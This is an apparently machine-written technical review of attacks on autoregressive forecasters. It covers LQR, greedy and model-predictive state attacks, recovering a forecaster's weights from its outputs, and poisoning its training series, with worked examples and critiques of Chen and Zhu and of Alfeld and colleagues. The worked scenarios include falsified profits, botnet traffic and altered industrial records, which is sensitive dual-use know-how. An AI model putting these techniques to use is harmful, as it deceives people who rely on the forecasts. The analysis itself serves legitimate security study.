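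The recursion printed in the paper needs correcting before it is programmed. The algorithm box in the published version has a misplaced A in the formula for Pₜ, whose first term should be CᵀQC, as it is in Chen and Zhu's algorithm for nonlinear environments. All the matrices are square, so code with the misprint runs without an error. In the example, the misprint would turn the second change from −0.76 into about −1.58 for the same value at step 1. The last term of rₜ also has the wrong sign in their appendix, which affects the predicted cost but not the changes.

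### Why caps and one-way changes do not fit

The derivation assumes that the attacker can reach the lowest point of the parabola wherever it lies, which a hard cap on the changes can prevent. In the three-step example, suppose the attacker can move the second value by at most 0.3, perhaps because some of the mill's heaters will be out of service. The LQR attacker would still start with −0.73, but its second change would be limited to −0.3 instead of −0.76, giving a total cost of 0.226. An attacker who accounts for the cap from the start makes a larger first change of −0.88 to compensate, which lowers the total cost to 0.214. So cutting the LQR changes down to the permitted size gives a valid attack but not generally the best one.

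The cap also breaks the recursion. The cost still to come follows one quadratic where the cap doesn't bind and another where it does, so no single pair Pₜ and qₜ describes it. The optimal policy then depends on the noise, which affects how likely the attacker is to run into the cap later. An attacker who ignores the noise can solve the remaining steps as a quadratic program, make only the first change and solve again at the next step. This method is called model predictive control. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) uses it against models that learn from a stream of data.

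The recursion fails in the same way if the attacker can change values in only one direction. Both changes in the three-step example are negative, so an attacker who can only add to the series has no useful move and the cost stays at 0.89. The botnet owner, who can create visits but not remove them, is in this position whenever the target lies below the natural forecast. The LQR solution therefore doesn't apply to the botnet, even though the botnet has to act step by step. It fits the mill reasonably well because the mill can both raise and lower its consumption.

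Even without limits, the solution depends on the attacker pulling the forecast towards a target. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) studies an attacker who instead tries to drive a controlled system as far from rest as possible, with a quadratic penalty on effort. The best attack there also comes from a matrix equation of the same family as the recursion for Pₜ, provided the effort weight is above a threshold. In the small environment, a repulsive attacker gains 0.36u² from a large change u to the second value and incurs a penalty of λu². If λ is below 0.36, the gain outgrows the penalty and the best change is infinite, whereas an attractive attacker has a finite best change for any positive λ.

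### Which forecasts the attacker wants to move

At any step the forecaster may publish forecasts for tomorrow, the day after and every later date up to T. The attacker need not care about all of them. Chen and Zhu give each pair of dates, when the forecast is made and what date it is for, its own weight between 0 and 1, and they illustrate three patterns:

- "Tomorrow" counts only next-step forecasts. This suits an attacker whose victim sets each day's production from the latest forecast.
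- "Last day" counts every forecast made for the final date, such as the settlement date of a contract.
- "All forecasts" counts everything.

For the longer forecasts, the term CᵀQC in the recursion becomes a sum of such terms with C, C² and so on, one for each forecast that counts. The target term in qₜ changes in the same way, and the rest of the recursion stays the same.

Their demonstration uses the small environment with T = 10, a target of 1 throughout and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They scale λ to the number of forecasts in the pattern, so that a pattern with many forecasts does not swamp the effort term. By their formula, λ is 0.09 for "tomorrow" and "last day", with nine forecasts each, and 0.45 for "all forecasts", with 45. Chen and Zhu plot the results and observe that all three attacks bring the chosen forecasts closer to the target on average. They do not list the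 changes, but the recursion gives them directly if the noise is set to zero:

| Step | Tomorrow | Last day | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −1.42 |
| 1 | −0.85 | −0.79 | −1.28 |
| 2 | −0.86 | −1.12 | −1.23 |
| 3 | −0.86 | −1.49 | −1.19 |
| 4 | −0.86 | −1.82 | −1.13 |
| 5 | −0.86 | −1.93 | −1.05 |
| 6 | −0.86 | −1.63 | −0.92 |
| 7 | −0.85 | −0.99 | −0.72 |
| 8 | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.43 |
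| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "tomorrow" attacker soon settles into making the same change at every step, because the environment keeps drifting back towards 2 and the attacker has to counter that drift to hold the forecast at about 1.07. An attacker who wants a forecast that the environment would not produce by itself has to keep making changes for as long as the attack lasts.

The "last day" attacker makes small changes at first, because a forecast for step 10 made at step 1 gives the current value a weight of only 0.6⁹, or about 0.01. The weight grows as step 10 approaches, and the attacker makes its largest changes in the middle of the period, driving the real value down to about −1.45 at step 6. Near the end, the weight is so high that a small change is enough, and a large one would overshoot.

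An attacker who cares about all forecasts makes the largest change at step 1, because nine forecasts count then and only one counts at step 9. As in the one-time attack, no change can bring both the next forecast and the one after it to the target of 1. If the next forecast is exactly 1, the forecaster's rule makes the following one 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.5. The attacker therefore pulls the near forecasts below the target to lower the distant ones.

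As in the one-time attack, targeting one date also changes the other forecasts. At step 6 of the "last day" attack, the next-step forecast is about 0.03, when it would normally be close to 2.1. The cost doesn't penalize this side effect. Only the penalty on effort limits the attacker's changes, and effort doesn't measure how noticeable a change is. Even the steady push of 0.86 is more than eight times the standard deviation of the noise.

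### A greedy attack that makes things worse

Chen and Zhu's second experiment compares the two policies in an environment of order 3. Each new value is 0.4 times the latest value, minus 0.3 times the one before, minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The series starts at 10 after two zeros and swings back and forth around zero. The forecaster's weights are close to the true ones, at 0.41, −0.29 and −0.68. Over a horizon of 15 steps, the attacker wants the next-step forecasts to swing half as widely as the real series would without interference.

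They ran 50 trials with different noise:

| Attack | Mean cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 1.20 |
| LQR | 11.5 | 0.02 |
| Greedy | 1,492 | 12.99 |

The LQR attacker removed more than 90% of the cost. The greedy attacker finished with a cost eleven times higher than if it had done nothing, and its forecasts diverged from the target. Chen and Zhu attribute this failure to short-sightedness. They don't work out how it happens, but it can be worked out from their coefficients.

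Each forecast gives a weight of 0.41 to the newest value and −0.68 to the value two steps older. If the greedy attacker raises the newest value by 1 to lift the next forecast by 0.41, that change lowers the forecast two steps later by 0.68. To cancel this drop, the attacker would have to raise what is then the newest value by 0.68 / 0.41, or about 1.66. Two steps after that, this larger increase lowers the forecast by even more.

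Combining the environment's rule with the greedy attacker's rule shows how fast the problem grows. With λ = 0.1, the greedy change turns the environment into

xₜ₊₁ = 0.593xₜ + 0.928xₜ₋₁ − 0.261xₜ₋₂ + 1.529 × target

where the target is the one for the forecast made at step t + 1. This is an autoregressive rule like any other, so the test for stationarity applies. The equation z³ − 0.593z² − 0.928z + 0.261 = 0 has a root of about 1.19, so a disturbance eventually grows by about 19% per step. Over 14 steps that is a factor of 11, and the cost grows with the square.

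Running this rule without noise gives a total cost of about 1,499, within one standard error of the reported mean. By step 14 the real value has reached about 42, in a series that would otherwise have stayed within 10 of zero, and the attacker's last change was about 53. The forecast at that point is −16.8, which is further from the target of −3.9 than the −7.5 it would have been with no attack.

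The match with the reported cost suggests that Chen and Zhu ran the experiment with λ = 0.1, although their printed scaling formula gives 0.1 × 14/15, or 0.093. At that value the root is about 1.22 and the greedy cost would be about 2,200, so a small reduction in the penalty on changes raises the greedy attacker's total cost by almost half. With no penalty on changes, the attacker would hit every target exactly and the changes would eventually grow by about 69% per step. Forcing a system's output to follow a path exactly can make the underlying system unstable, a hazard well known in control engineering.

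The LQR attacker avoids the trap because Pₜ₊₁ and qₜ₊₁ include the later cost of each change. With the same λ and a long horizon, the largest root under its policy has an absolute value of about 0.79, so disturbances die out. The environment's own largest roots have an absolute value of about 1.016, so its swings widen very slowly when nobody interferes. Unlike the greedy attacker, the LQR attacker is also guaranteed an average cost no higher than that of doing nothing, because making no changes is one of the policies it could have chosen.

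Chen and Zhu report a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁶¹ for the difference between the two attacks and conclude that it clearly demonstrates the failure of the greedy policy. The greedy policy undoubtedly fails in this environment, but all 50 trials share the same environment, forecaster and target, and differ only in noise that is tiny next to a starting value of 10. The test rules out chance variation in the noise as the explanation, but it doesn't measure how often greedy attacks diverge in other systems. In the three-step example, the greedy attacker did almost as well as the LQR attacker.

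Even in the order-3 environment, the greedy attack no longer diverges once the effort weight λ exceeds about 0.144, because the heavier penalty on effort keeps the attacker from chasing each target so closely. At λ = 0.2, the largest root has an absolute value of about 0.80, and disturbances die out nearly as fast as they do under the LQR policy at λ = 0.1. A greedy attacker who noticed the forecasts diverging could therefore stop this by raising λ, without solving the recursion.

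## When the environment is nonlinear or the attacker lacks the model

The LQR policy is exact only if the environment follows a linear rule and the attacker knows both that rule and the forecaster's. Many real series are nonlinear. A recession, for instance, may not behave like a boom in reverse. Most outsiders also don't know both rules. Chen and Zhu deal with both problems by having the attacker replan at every step.

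### Planning again at every step

Under model predictive control, the attacker plans a sequence of changes while ignoring future noise, makes only the first change, then plans again. In a linear environment without caps, this reproduces the LQR policy exactly if the horizon, the number of steps in each plan, always extends to the last date, because noise does not affect that policy.

A shorter horizon saves computation but can miss delayed effects. In the order-3 environment where the greedy attack diverged, raising the newest value by 1 changes the next three forecasts by +0.41, −0.13 and −0.85. An attacker who replans at every step, with an effort weight of 0.1, gets these results:

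| Forecasts counted in each plan | Long-run change in a disturbance per step |
|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | grows by 19% |
| 2 | grows by 3% |
| 3 | shrinks by 22% |
| All remaining (LQR, long horizon) | shrinks by 21% |

The large opposite effect arrives in the third forecast, so planning over two is not enough. A plan that includes the third damps disturbances about as well as the full solution.

Some attacks need a much longer planning horizon. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) describes an attack on a program that sorts a stream of numbers into two clusters and adjusts the cluster centres after each number. The true centres were −1 and 1, and the attacker wanted the program to settle on −3 and 3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total loss was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 with a greedy attack and 1,265 with plans reaching 100 steps ahead. An attacker who knew every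 future number in advance had a loss of 1,256. The planning attacker made large changes early, accepting a high immediate loss to move the centres quickly, and needed only small changes later.

On seven of ten real data sets, the planning attacker looked 80 steps ahead and matched the all-knowing attacker. On the other three, a limit of 24 hours on a desktop processor for 300 changes restricted it to looking 20 steps ahead, and its results fell between those of the greedy attacker and the best possible. Planning against a short autoregressive model takes far less time because each plan is a small quadratic problem.

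### Why replanning copes with hard caps

Unlike the LQR recursion, model predictive control only has to find a sequence of changes starting from the current value, and the attacker can add the caps as constraints. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this problem is a convex quadratic program if the environment and the caps are linear and the cost is quadratic.

In the three-step example, the environment's next value is 1 plus half the current one, and the attacker wants both forecasts to be 1. If the two changes may total at most 1 in size, the best plan is −0.52 followed by −0.48, at a cost of 0.212. A greedy attacker uses 0.65 of the budget on the first change, leaving 0.35, and ends with a cost of 0.223. After the first change, the planning attacker solves the problem again with the remaining budget of 0.48 and the new value, which depends on the noise.

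The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists stability and the risk of reaching a point from which no permitted plan exists as the two key concerns with this method. An attacker limited only in the size of the changes never faces that risk, since making no change is always permitted. An attacker who must also keep the series within a plausible range might, because one large disturbance can push the series out of that range.

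Stability remains a concern when the attacker's changes are capped. *Robust Data-Driven Receding-Horizon Control for LQR with Input Constraints* (2025) gives a method that solves a new optimization problem at each step, keeps every change within a cap and provably brings the system to rest. The proof requires a system that would settle down without control. The order-3 environment narrowly fails this condition because its swings grow by about 1.6% per step on their own, so an attacker with small caps could permanently lose control of the series.

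### Linearising around a trial path

If the environment is nonlinear, computing each plan is hard. The attacker can reduce the computation by approximating the environment with one linear model and relying on replanning to correct the errors. *Handling Control System Optimality* (2026) describes this approach as treating the linear model only as a practical shortcut, whereas LQR treats it as valid for the whole period.

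Chen and Zhu use a more accurate method, the iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iLQR), which fits a separate linear model at each point along a path. Li and Todorov (2004), in *Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator Design for Nonlinear Biological Movement Systems*, introduced it and applied it to a model of the human arm. For an attack on a forecaster it works like this:

1. Choose trial changes, such as none at all, and run the environment's rule without noise to get a trial path.
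2. At each point on the path, replace the rule with the straight line that touches it there.
3. Solve the resulting linear problem by working backwards, as in LQR, with a different environment matrix A for each step.
4. Put the new changes through the true rule to get a new path.
5. Repeat until the path stops moving.

The forecaster's model is already linear, so only the environment needs a linear approximation. If the environment follows a smooth rule, the approximation's error grows with the square of the distance from the trial path, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026).

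A threshold model follows one linear rule when recent values are on one side of a limit and another when they are on the other. Suppose the three-step environment follows its usual rule, 1 plus half the current value, when that value is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, the next value is 1 plus twice the current one. The starting value is 0, the target is 1, the effort weight is 0.1, and there is no budget.

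| Attack | First change | Second change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.890 |
| iLQR, first pass | −0.73 | −0.76 | 0.248 |
| iLQR, second pass | −0.96 | −0.71 | 0.163 |
| Best possible | −0.50 | −0.85 | 0.157 |

Without an attack, the value at step 1 is 1, which is above the threshold, so the first pass uses the usual rule and returns the old LQR solution. But the first change in that solution lowers the value to 0.27, where the other rule applies and raises the next value much more than planned. The second pass accounts for this and ends on the same side of the threshold as it began, so a third pass would change nothing.

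The best attack stops exactly at 0.5, so the gentler rule still applies. iLQR cannot find this attack because its linear approximation on either side of the threshold does not capture the jump. This illustrates what Li and Todorov mean by a locally optimal solution. The loss here is only 4%, but the method does not guarantee that it will stay that small.

### The US GNP test

Chen and Zhu tested model predictive control, with iLQR as the planner, on growth in US gross national product (GNP). The environment was a threshold model. The forecaster used an AR(2) model, which applies the same rule in good times and bad, so it is somewhat wrong even without an attack.

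Over 50 trials, the mean cost was 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ with no attack, 3.03 × 10⁻⁴ with the planned attack and 3.23 × 10⁻⁴ with the greedy one. The costs are small because they are sums of squared growth rates, and 1% growth is 0.01. The planned attack cut the cost by 56% and the greedy attack by 53%. In the order-3 environment, by contrast, the planned attack cut the cost by more than 90%, while the greedy attack made it eleven times larger.

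A greedy attacker probably loses little on the growth data because the delayed effects of its changes mostly push forecasts in the same direction as the immediate effect. Growth carries over weakly from one quarter to the next, mostly with the same sign. Suppose, in round figures, that 0.35 of any change survives into the next quarter and that the forecaster gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1 to the last two values. Raising the newest value by 1 then raises the next three forecasts by 0.30, 0.21 and 0.07. A greedy attacker ignores the second and third effects but still benefits from them. With the order-3 forecaster, by contrast, the delayed effect has the opposite sign and is twice the size of the immediate one.

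Small weights also explain why neither attack got close to its target. To move the next forecast by 0.01 through a weight of 0.3, the attacker has to change real growth by 0.033, and the effort penalty discourages that. No attacker could eliminate all of the remaining cost, because some of it comes from noise that arrives after the attacker has chosen the change.

The GNP test is evidence that the method runs on a nonlinear model fitted to real data. It is weak evidence that planning is worthwhile in such an environment, because a one-step rule achieved almost all of the benefit. Nobody can adjust a country's output each quarter to manipulate a forecast, so the attack costs are of little use for judging a practical threat.

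### Reading the model off its forecasts

In the weekly example, Tuesday's value and the three forecasts revealed both weights, on the assumption that the model had no constant. An attacker who also sees Monday's value can drop that assumption. With observed values of 1 and 2 and forecasts of 0.4, −1 and −0.74, the model must satisfy

2θ₁ + θ₂ + α = 0.4

0.4θ₁ + 2θ₂ + α = −1

−θ₁ + 0.4θ₂ + α = −0.74

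Subtracting the second equation from the first, and the third from the second, removes the constant:

1.6θ₁ − θ₂ = 1.4

1.4θ₁ + 1.6θ₂ = −0.26

The solution is θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6, and substituting these back gives α = 0. In general, an attacker who can see the real series can work out the parameters of a recursive forecaster with p weights and a constant from p + 1 forecasts.

The attacker can also test a guess about the model's order. If the model used only one past value and no constant, each forecast would be the same multiple of the value before it. Here the multiples are 0.2, −2.5 and 0.74, which rules that model out. To confirm order 2 with a constant, the attacker would need a fourth forecast, since any three forecasts that give solvable equations will fit that model.

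Some forecasters publish only the next step, which gives the attacker one equation a day. That is enough to recover the weights if the series varies, but if it barely moves, the equations are nearly identical and rounding makes the estimate inaccurate. In the small environment, the forecaster predicts 0.9 plus 0.6 times the current value, and the series stays close to 2 when left alone. On two days with values of 2.0 and 2.1, the forecasts are 2.10 and 2.16, published as 2.1 and 2.2, so the attacker estimates a weight of 1.0. If the attacker first pushes the value down to 1.0, the forecast is 1.5, and comparing it with the 2.1 forecast from a value of 2.0 gives the correct weight of 0.6.

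Neural forecasters have far too many weights for this. Attackers without access to such a model can use only input-output queries, as in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*.

### Learning the rules during the attack

The environment's rule is harder to recover than the forecaster's because real values contain noise. Chen and Zhu combine estimation, which control engineers call system identification, with model predictive control:

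1. The attacker watches for a while without interfering and records the values and the published forecasts.
2. From a window of recent data, the attacker estimates the environment's rule by fitting each value to the ones before it. Once the attack has begun, the attacker must first subtract its own change from each value, or it would mistake its own influence for the environment's behaviour.
3. From the forecasts in the same window, the attacker estimates the forecaster's rule.
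4. The attacker plans several steps ahead as if both estimates were correct, and makes the first change.
5. When the next value and forecasts appear, the window moves forward and the attacker returns to the second step.

Over 100 trials, this attack had a mean cost of 4.20, nearly three times the 1.43 for an attacker who knew both rules from the start. The attack was also unstable for a time before it brought the forecasts to the target.

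Estimation error probably caused that spell. If changes carried no penalty and an attacker in the small environment simply cancelled the drift it expected, each disturbance would be multiplied at the next step by the difference between the true and estimated weights. With one weight, the series diverges only if the estimate is off by more than 1. After 100 quiet observations, the typical error in a weight of 0.5 is about 0.09, so divergence is very unlikely. But errors in several weights can reinforce each other, and a badly chosen policy can diverge even when the attacker knows every weight exactly, as happened in the order-3 environment. Planning further ahead doesn't necessarily help, because a wrong model's error grows along the horizon.

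The unstable period probably also helps to end itself, because large swings carry a lot of information. In the small environment, where noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker learns about as much about the weight from a single push of 1 as from 100 quiet observations. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between attackers of industrial control systems who only listen and those who inject signals. Attackers who only listen are hard to notice but may need a long time to learn the system, particularly if it is mostly in a steady state. Attackers who inject signals learn faster but cause abnormal behaviour that others may see. Chen and Zhu's attacker listens first and then learns from its own interference.

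Fernandes and colleagues also tried to spoil the attacker's estimates. In a simulated motor controller, they added small changes to the signals an eavesdropper would record, concentrated in the two seconds after each switch between on and off. They chose the changes to mislead neural networks trained to copy the motor. In the median case, the copies' largest error was about 2.1 times that caused by random noise of equal strength, and for a standard linear estimation method the ratio was about 9. Because the changes repeat at every switch, an eavesdropper might expose them by averaging many switches. The researchers intend the technique for decoy systems, because on a working system it could disturb the process. A forecaster that falsified its published forecasts this way would have a similar problem, since honest users rely on them too.

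The estimating attack depends on conditions that the forecaster partly controls, the first being that the forecasts are visible. If the forecaster keeps them private, the attacker can no longer use the exact equations from the weekly example, but can still fit a model of the same order to the public history. The forecaster probably estimated its weights from that history too, so the attacker's estimates will often be close to the forecaster's. They will be less accurate if the forecaster used private data or a different period.

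The attacker also needs a quiet period before the attack. A paper mill with years of demand records already has one. A trader who wants to move a forecast for next week's settlement may not, and would then have to start with poor estimates and risk an unstable spell during the attack.

Finally, the forecaster's weights must stay fixed while the attacker learns them. If the forecaster refits the model every month, the attacker's window will contain forecasts from two models after each refit, and the estimated weights will fall somewhere between the old and new ones until the old forecasts drop out. But refitting can also help the attacker, because the new weights are fitted to data the attacker has already changed.

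## Changing the data from which the model is fitted

Unlike the attacks described so far, a training-time attack changes the model's weights by altering the data used to estimate them. The company owner does this by shifting profits between quarters.

### From a series to a regression table

One standard way to estimate an autoregressive model is least squares. The forecaster first rearranges the series into a table with one row for each value that the model should predict. For six values, a to f, and a model of order 2, the table is:

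| Value to predict | One step earlier | Two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| f | e | d |
| e | d | c |
| d | c | b |
| c | b | a |

Each value repeats along a diagonal, which makes this a Hankel matrix. The value c appears three times, once as a value to predict and twice as a predictor. In a model of order p, a value in the middle of the series appears p + 1 times. A series of 100 values and a model with seven weights give 93 rows of eight entries, so the forecaster fits the model to 744 numbers, of which the attacker can choose only 100 independently.

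According to Alfeld and colleagues, earlier attacks on linear regression changed either the predictors or the values to predict. In a time series, an attacker can rarely change one without the other, because every value except the first p and the last is both a predictor and a value to predict.

The series 1, 2, 1, 2 gives three training rows for a model with one weight and no constant: predicting 2 from 1, 1 from 2, and 2 from 1. The least-squares weight is the sum of the products of predictor and target divided by the sum of the squared predictors, which is 6 / 6 = 1.0. Raising the last value to 3 changes one product and no predictor, so the weight becomes 7 / 6, or about 1.17.

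Raising the third value from 1 to 1.5 changes two rows. In the second row, it is the value to predict, and the increase adds 1 to the sum of products. In the third row, it is the predictor, and the increase adds another 1 to the sum of products and 1.25 to the sum of squared predictors. The weight becomes 8 / 7.25, or about 1.10.

The two values also respond differently to a larger push. Each further unit on the last value adds another 0.17 to the weight. The third value can raise the weight to at most about 1.12, at around 1.8. At 3 the weight is back to 1.0, and beyond that it falls towards zero. Because pushing a value in the middle of the series too far lowers the weight again, the problem no longer has the bowl shape that made the one-time attack on a fixed model easy to solve.

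### The two-level problem

In their 2019 paper, Alfeld and colleagues write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. Let X be the predictor columns of the table and y the column of values to predict, both built from the altered series. The forecaster chooses the weights θ that minimise ½‖Xθ − y‖², where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The attacker chooses the changes δ to minimise

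½‖θ − θ_target‖², subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ C

θ_target is the weight vector the attacker wants the forecaster to learn, and C is the upper limit on the total size of the changes. The attacker knows the whole series and the fitting method.

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, formulate the same kind of problem for controllers designed from recorded data. They point out that the problem is not convex in general, so their gradient method finds only a local optimum.

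To improve an attack, the attacker needs to know how the weights respond to a small change in each value. Differentiating the least-squares solution gives

dθ = (XᵀX)⁻¹[Xᵀ(dy − dX θ) + dXᵀ(y − Xθ)]

where dX and dy are small changes to the table and dθ is the resulting change in the weights. Each altered value enters dX and dy wherever the Hankel arrangement puts it. Alfeld and colleagues compute the response of the fit and the response of the table separately and multiply the two, so an attacker facing a different preparation of the data only has to replace one factor. For a model with a constant, for example, the forecaster adds a column of ones to the table, and the attacker adds one more matrix to the product.

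For the series 1, 2, 1, 2, a small increase in each value changes the weight by 0, −0.33, +0.33 and +0.17 per unit, respectively. An attacker who wants a larger weight can therefore lower the second value or raise the third, which makes neighbouring values more alike.

The attacker uses these responses to run projected gradient descent, a method of many small steps that attackers also use against neural forecasters. They start with small random changes and refit the model after every step, because each step alters the responses. Whenever the total size of the changes exceeds C, they scale every change down by the same factor to bring the total back to C.

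With C = 0.5 in the small series, moving the full distance along the first set of responses changes the series to 1, 1.67, 1.33, 2.17 and gives a weight of 1.22. Further steps raise the weight to about 1.25. Using the whole budget on the third value alone gives a weight of 1.10, and using it on the last value alone gives 1.08.

The formula also shows that when the predictors vary little, XᵀX is small and its inverse is large, so a given change shifts the weights further. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) similarly concludes that, in systems with a control input, an attacker who wants to spoil a least-squares estimate benefits from reducing the variation in the data.

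Most attackers don't need the model to have particular weights. In the weekly example, with Monday at 1 and Tuesday at 2, every pair of weights for which 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 gives a Wednesday forecast of 1. An attacker who cares only about Wednesday's forecast could use whichever pair takes the least effort to produce. The method allows this, since it works with any loss that has a gradient, but Alfeld and colleagues test only the version with target weights.

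### The 2019 experiment

Alfeld and colleagues drew 100 random stationary models of order 7, an order suited to daily data with a weekly pattern. From each they generated a series of 100 values, with noise of standard deviation 1, and fitted a model to it. Around each fitted model they placed 150 target models, 50 at each of three distances, which were the 5th, 25th and 50th percentiles of the distances between the 100 fitted models. Even the nearest targets were therefore about as far from the fitted model as one of the closest unrelated models.

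The attacker had a budget of 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 for the total size of the changes. The text counts 45,000 attacks, which matches three budgets. The results cover four, which makes 60,000. The mean losses are below, with a first row added for an attacker who changes nothing, whose loss is half the squared distance:

| Budget | Target at distance 1.294 | Target at distance 1.399 | Target at distance 1.514 |
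|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.837 | 0.979 | 1.146 |
| 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.502 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.446 | 0.580 |

The medians are slightly higher than the means throughout.

Alfeld and colleagues subtract the first loss, 0.393, from the distance of 1.294 and conclude that the smallest budget moved the model by 0.911 on average, though the subtraction gives 0.901. But they define the loss as half a squared distance, so it can't be subtracted from a distance. A loss of 0.393 corresponds to a remaining distance of √(2 × 0.393), or about 0.89, so the model moved about 0.41 towards the target.

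They are also surprised that the loss grows much faster than the distance to the target. From the nearest targets to the farthest, the distance rises by 17%, while the loss at the smallest budget rises by 84%. They consider whether the search got stuck in local minima but reject this because larger budgets keep lowering the loss. They leave the effect unexplained.

Most of it probably arises because the attacker has further to go to reach distant targets. At the smallest budget, the attack lowers the loss by nearly the same amount at all three distances (0.44, 0.41 and 0.42). Half the squared distance is already 37% larger for the farthest targets than for the nearest, and subtracting 0.42 from both widens the difference to about 74%. So distant targets are not unusually hard to approach.

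The smallest budget raises a different question. It lowers the loss by more than 0.4, while the next 1.75 of budget lowers it by only another 0.10 to 0.14. As long as the changes are small, the weights should move roughly in proportion to them. For a long series from a model with one weight θ and noise of standard deviation 1, the derivative above implies that shifting the fitted weight by s takes changes of total size

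s√(n/2) / (1 − θ²)

where n is the number of values. With n = 100 and θ = 0, a budget of 0.25 moves the weight by about 0.035. A model with seven weights can be more sensitive than this, but hardly sensitive enough to explain an average shift of 0.41. The experiment did not include a budget of zero, which would have shown whether the attacks really started from a loss of 0.84. Until someone repeats it with that check, the first row of attacks is weak support for the claim that a tiny change to a series moves its fitted model a long way.

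Comparing the budgets with the distances, as Alfeld and colleagues do, is also of little use because the two have different units. Recording prices in cents instead of dollars multiplies every change by 100 but doesn't change the weights. The experiment measured only weights, on artificial series, so a buyer can't learn from it how far a company's owner could move a profit forecast.

### Rewriting the whole history

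An attacker who could edit the regression table, not just the series, could skip the search. In a table with one weight, adding 0.1 times the predictor to each value to be predicted raises the fitted weight by exactly 0.1. But no series could produce the altered table, because the same observation would have two different values. In the small example, the second observation would be 2.1 as a value to predict and still 2 as a predictor.

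Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, solve this consistency problem for recordings of a physical system. Their attacker falsifies the recorded states so that any controller designed from them will make the real system unstable. One version of the attack alters only the "next value" entries, which works if the records are stored as separate pairs. The other carries each change forward into the next step, so that the false record is a possible history of a single system. This second version shifts the rule the data appear to follow by exactly the amount the attacker chose, and the attacker needs only the recorded data to compute the changes.

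Their attack needs a shift of at least 2 to guarantee instability whatever controller the engineer picks. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, with 15 recorded steps, a shift of that size made the false record grow exponentially. A forecast attacker usually wants a much smaller shift and can keep the apparent rule stationary.

The equivalent attack on an autoregressive series is to replay its history under a different rule. The attacker estimates the noise at each step, then regenerates the series with the same noise and the desired weight on the previous value. Suppose the true weight is 0.5, the attacker wants 0.6, and the noise has standard deviation 1. Replaying the series then changes a typical value by about 0.2, whereas the attack that minimises the total size of the changes achieves the same shift with about 0.09 per value. Replaying needs larger changes, but it produces a plausible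 series from the false rule, with the same noise as the original.

Neither figure depends on the length of the series, so a longer history does not protect a forecaster against an attacker who can rewrite all of it. It does help against an attacker who can alter only a few values, because the effect of any single value shrinks as the table grows.

### Refitting on a rolling window

Many forecasters refit their models continually, whereas the buyer of a company fits the model once. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) calls it common practice to update a model whenever new observations arrive. He tested ten machine-learning and neural models on two large sets of retail sales and found that less frequent retraining maintained accuracy and required less computation. His models are also global, so each learns from all the series. False sales of one product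 therefore affect the weights used to forecast every other product, although one series among the 28,298 in his Walmart data has little influence.

When a forecaster refits before each forecast, a false value can change both the fitted weights and the inputs to the forecast. Suppose a model predicts each value by multiplying the previous one by a single weight, fitted by least squares. On the series 1, 2, 1, 2, the weight is 1.0 and the next forecast is 2. If the attacker reports the last value as 3 and the weight stays fixed, the forecast is 3. If the forecaster refits first, the weight becomes about 1.17 and the forecast 3.5.

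The false value then stays in the data until the window has moved past it. Suppose the forecaster always fits the model to the last four values and the real series goes on alternating between 1 and 2:

| Values in the window | Weight, honest | Weight, altered | Forecast, honest | Forecast, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, **3** | 1.00 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 2, 1, **3**, 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
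| 1, **3**, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| **3**, 1, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a fixed weight, only the first forecast would change, because the model uses only the latest value. With refitting, four change, and three of them fall, which is bad for an attacker who wants high forecasts. When the 3 is the newest value, it is a target with an ordinary predictor, and this raises the weight. One step later, the 3 is the predictor and an ordinary 1 is the target, which lowers the weight. A greedy attacker would account for only the first effect.

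A state attack behaves differently because the real process carries the change forward, and the later rows follow the true rule. In Chen and Zhu's small environment, where each value is 1 plus half the one before, a steady downward push of 0.86 held the forecast near 1 and the real value near 0.28. A forecaster who refits on data from that period will learn a constant of about 0.14 and a weight of 0.5. The refitted model will then correctly predict 0.28, well below the attacker's target.

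To get a forecast of 1 from this forecaster, the attacker has to make the real value settle at 1, which takes a steady push of only 0.5. This is a smaller push than the attack would need without refitting, but the forecast is correct for as long as the attacker keeps pushing, so refitting removes the gap between forecast and real value that a steady state attack would otherwise maintain. When the attacker stops, the gap returns with the opposite sign and lasts until the window has filled with new data.

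The linear-quadratic regulator also cannot solve the problem when the model is refitted. Chen and Zhu's exact solution requires a fixed forecast matrix C, but refitting changes C at every step, and its entries are ratios that depend on all the values in the window.

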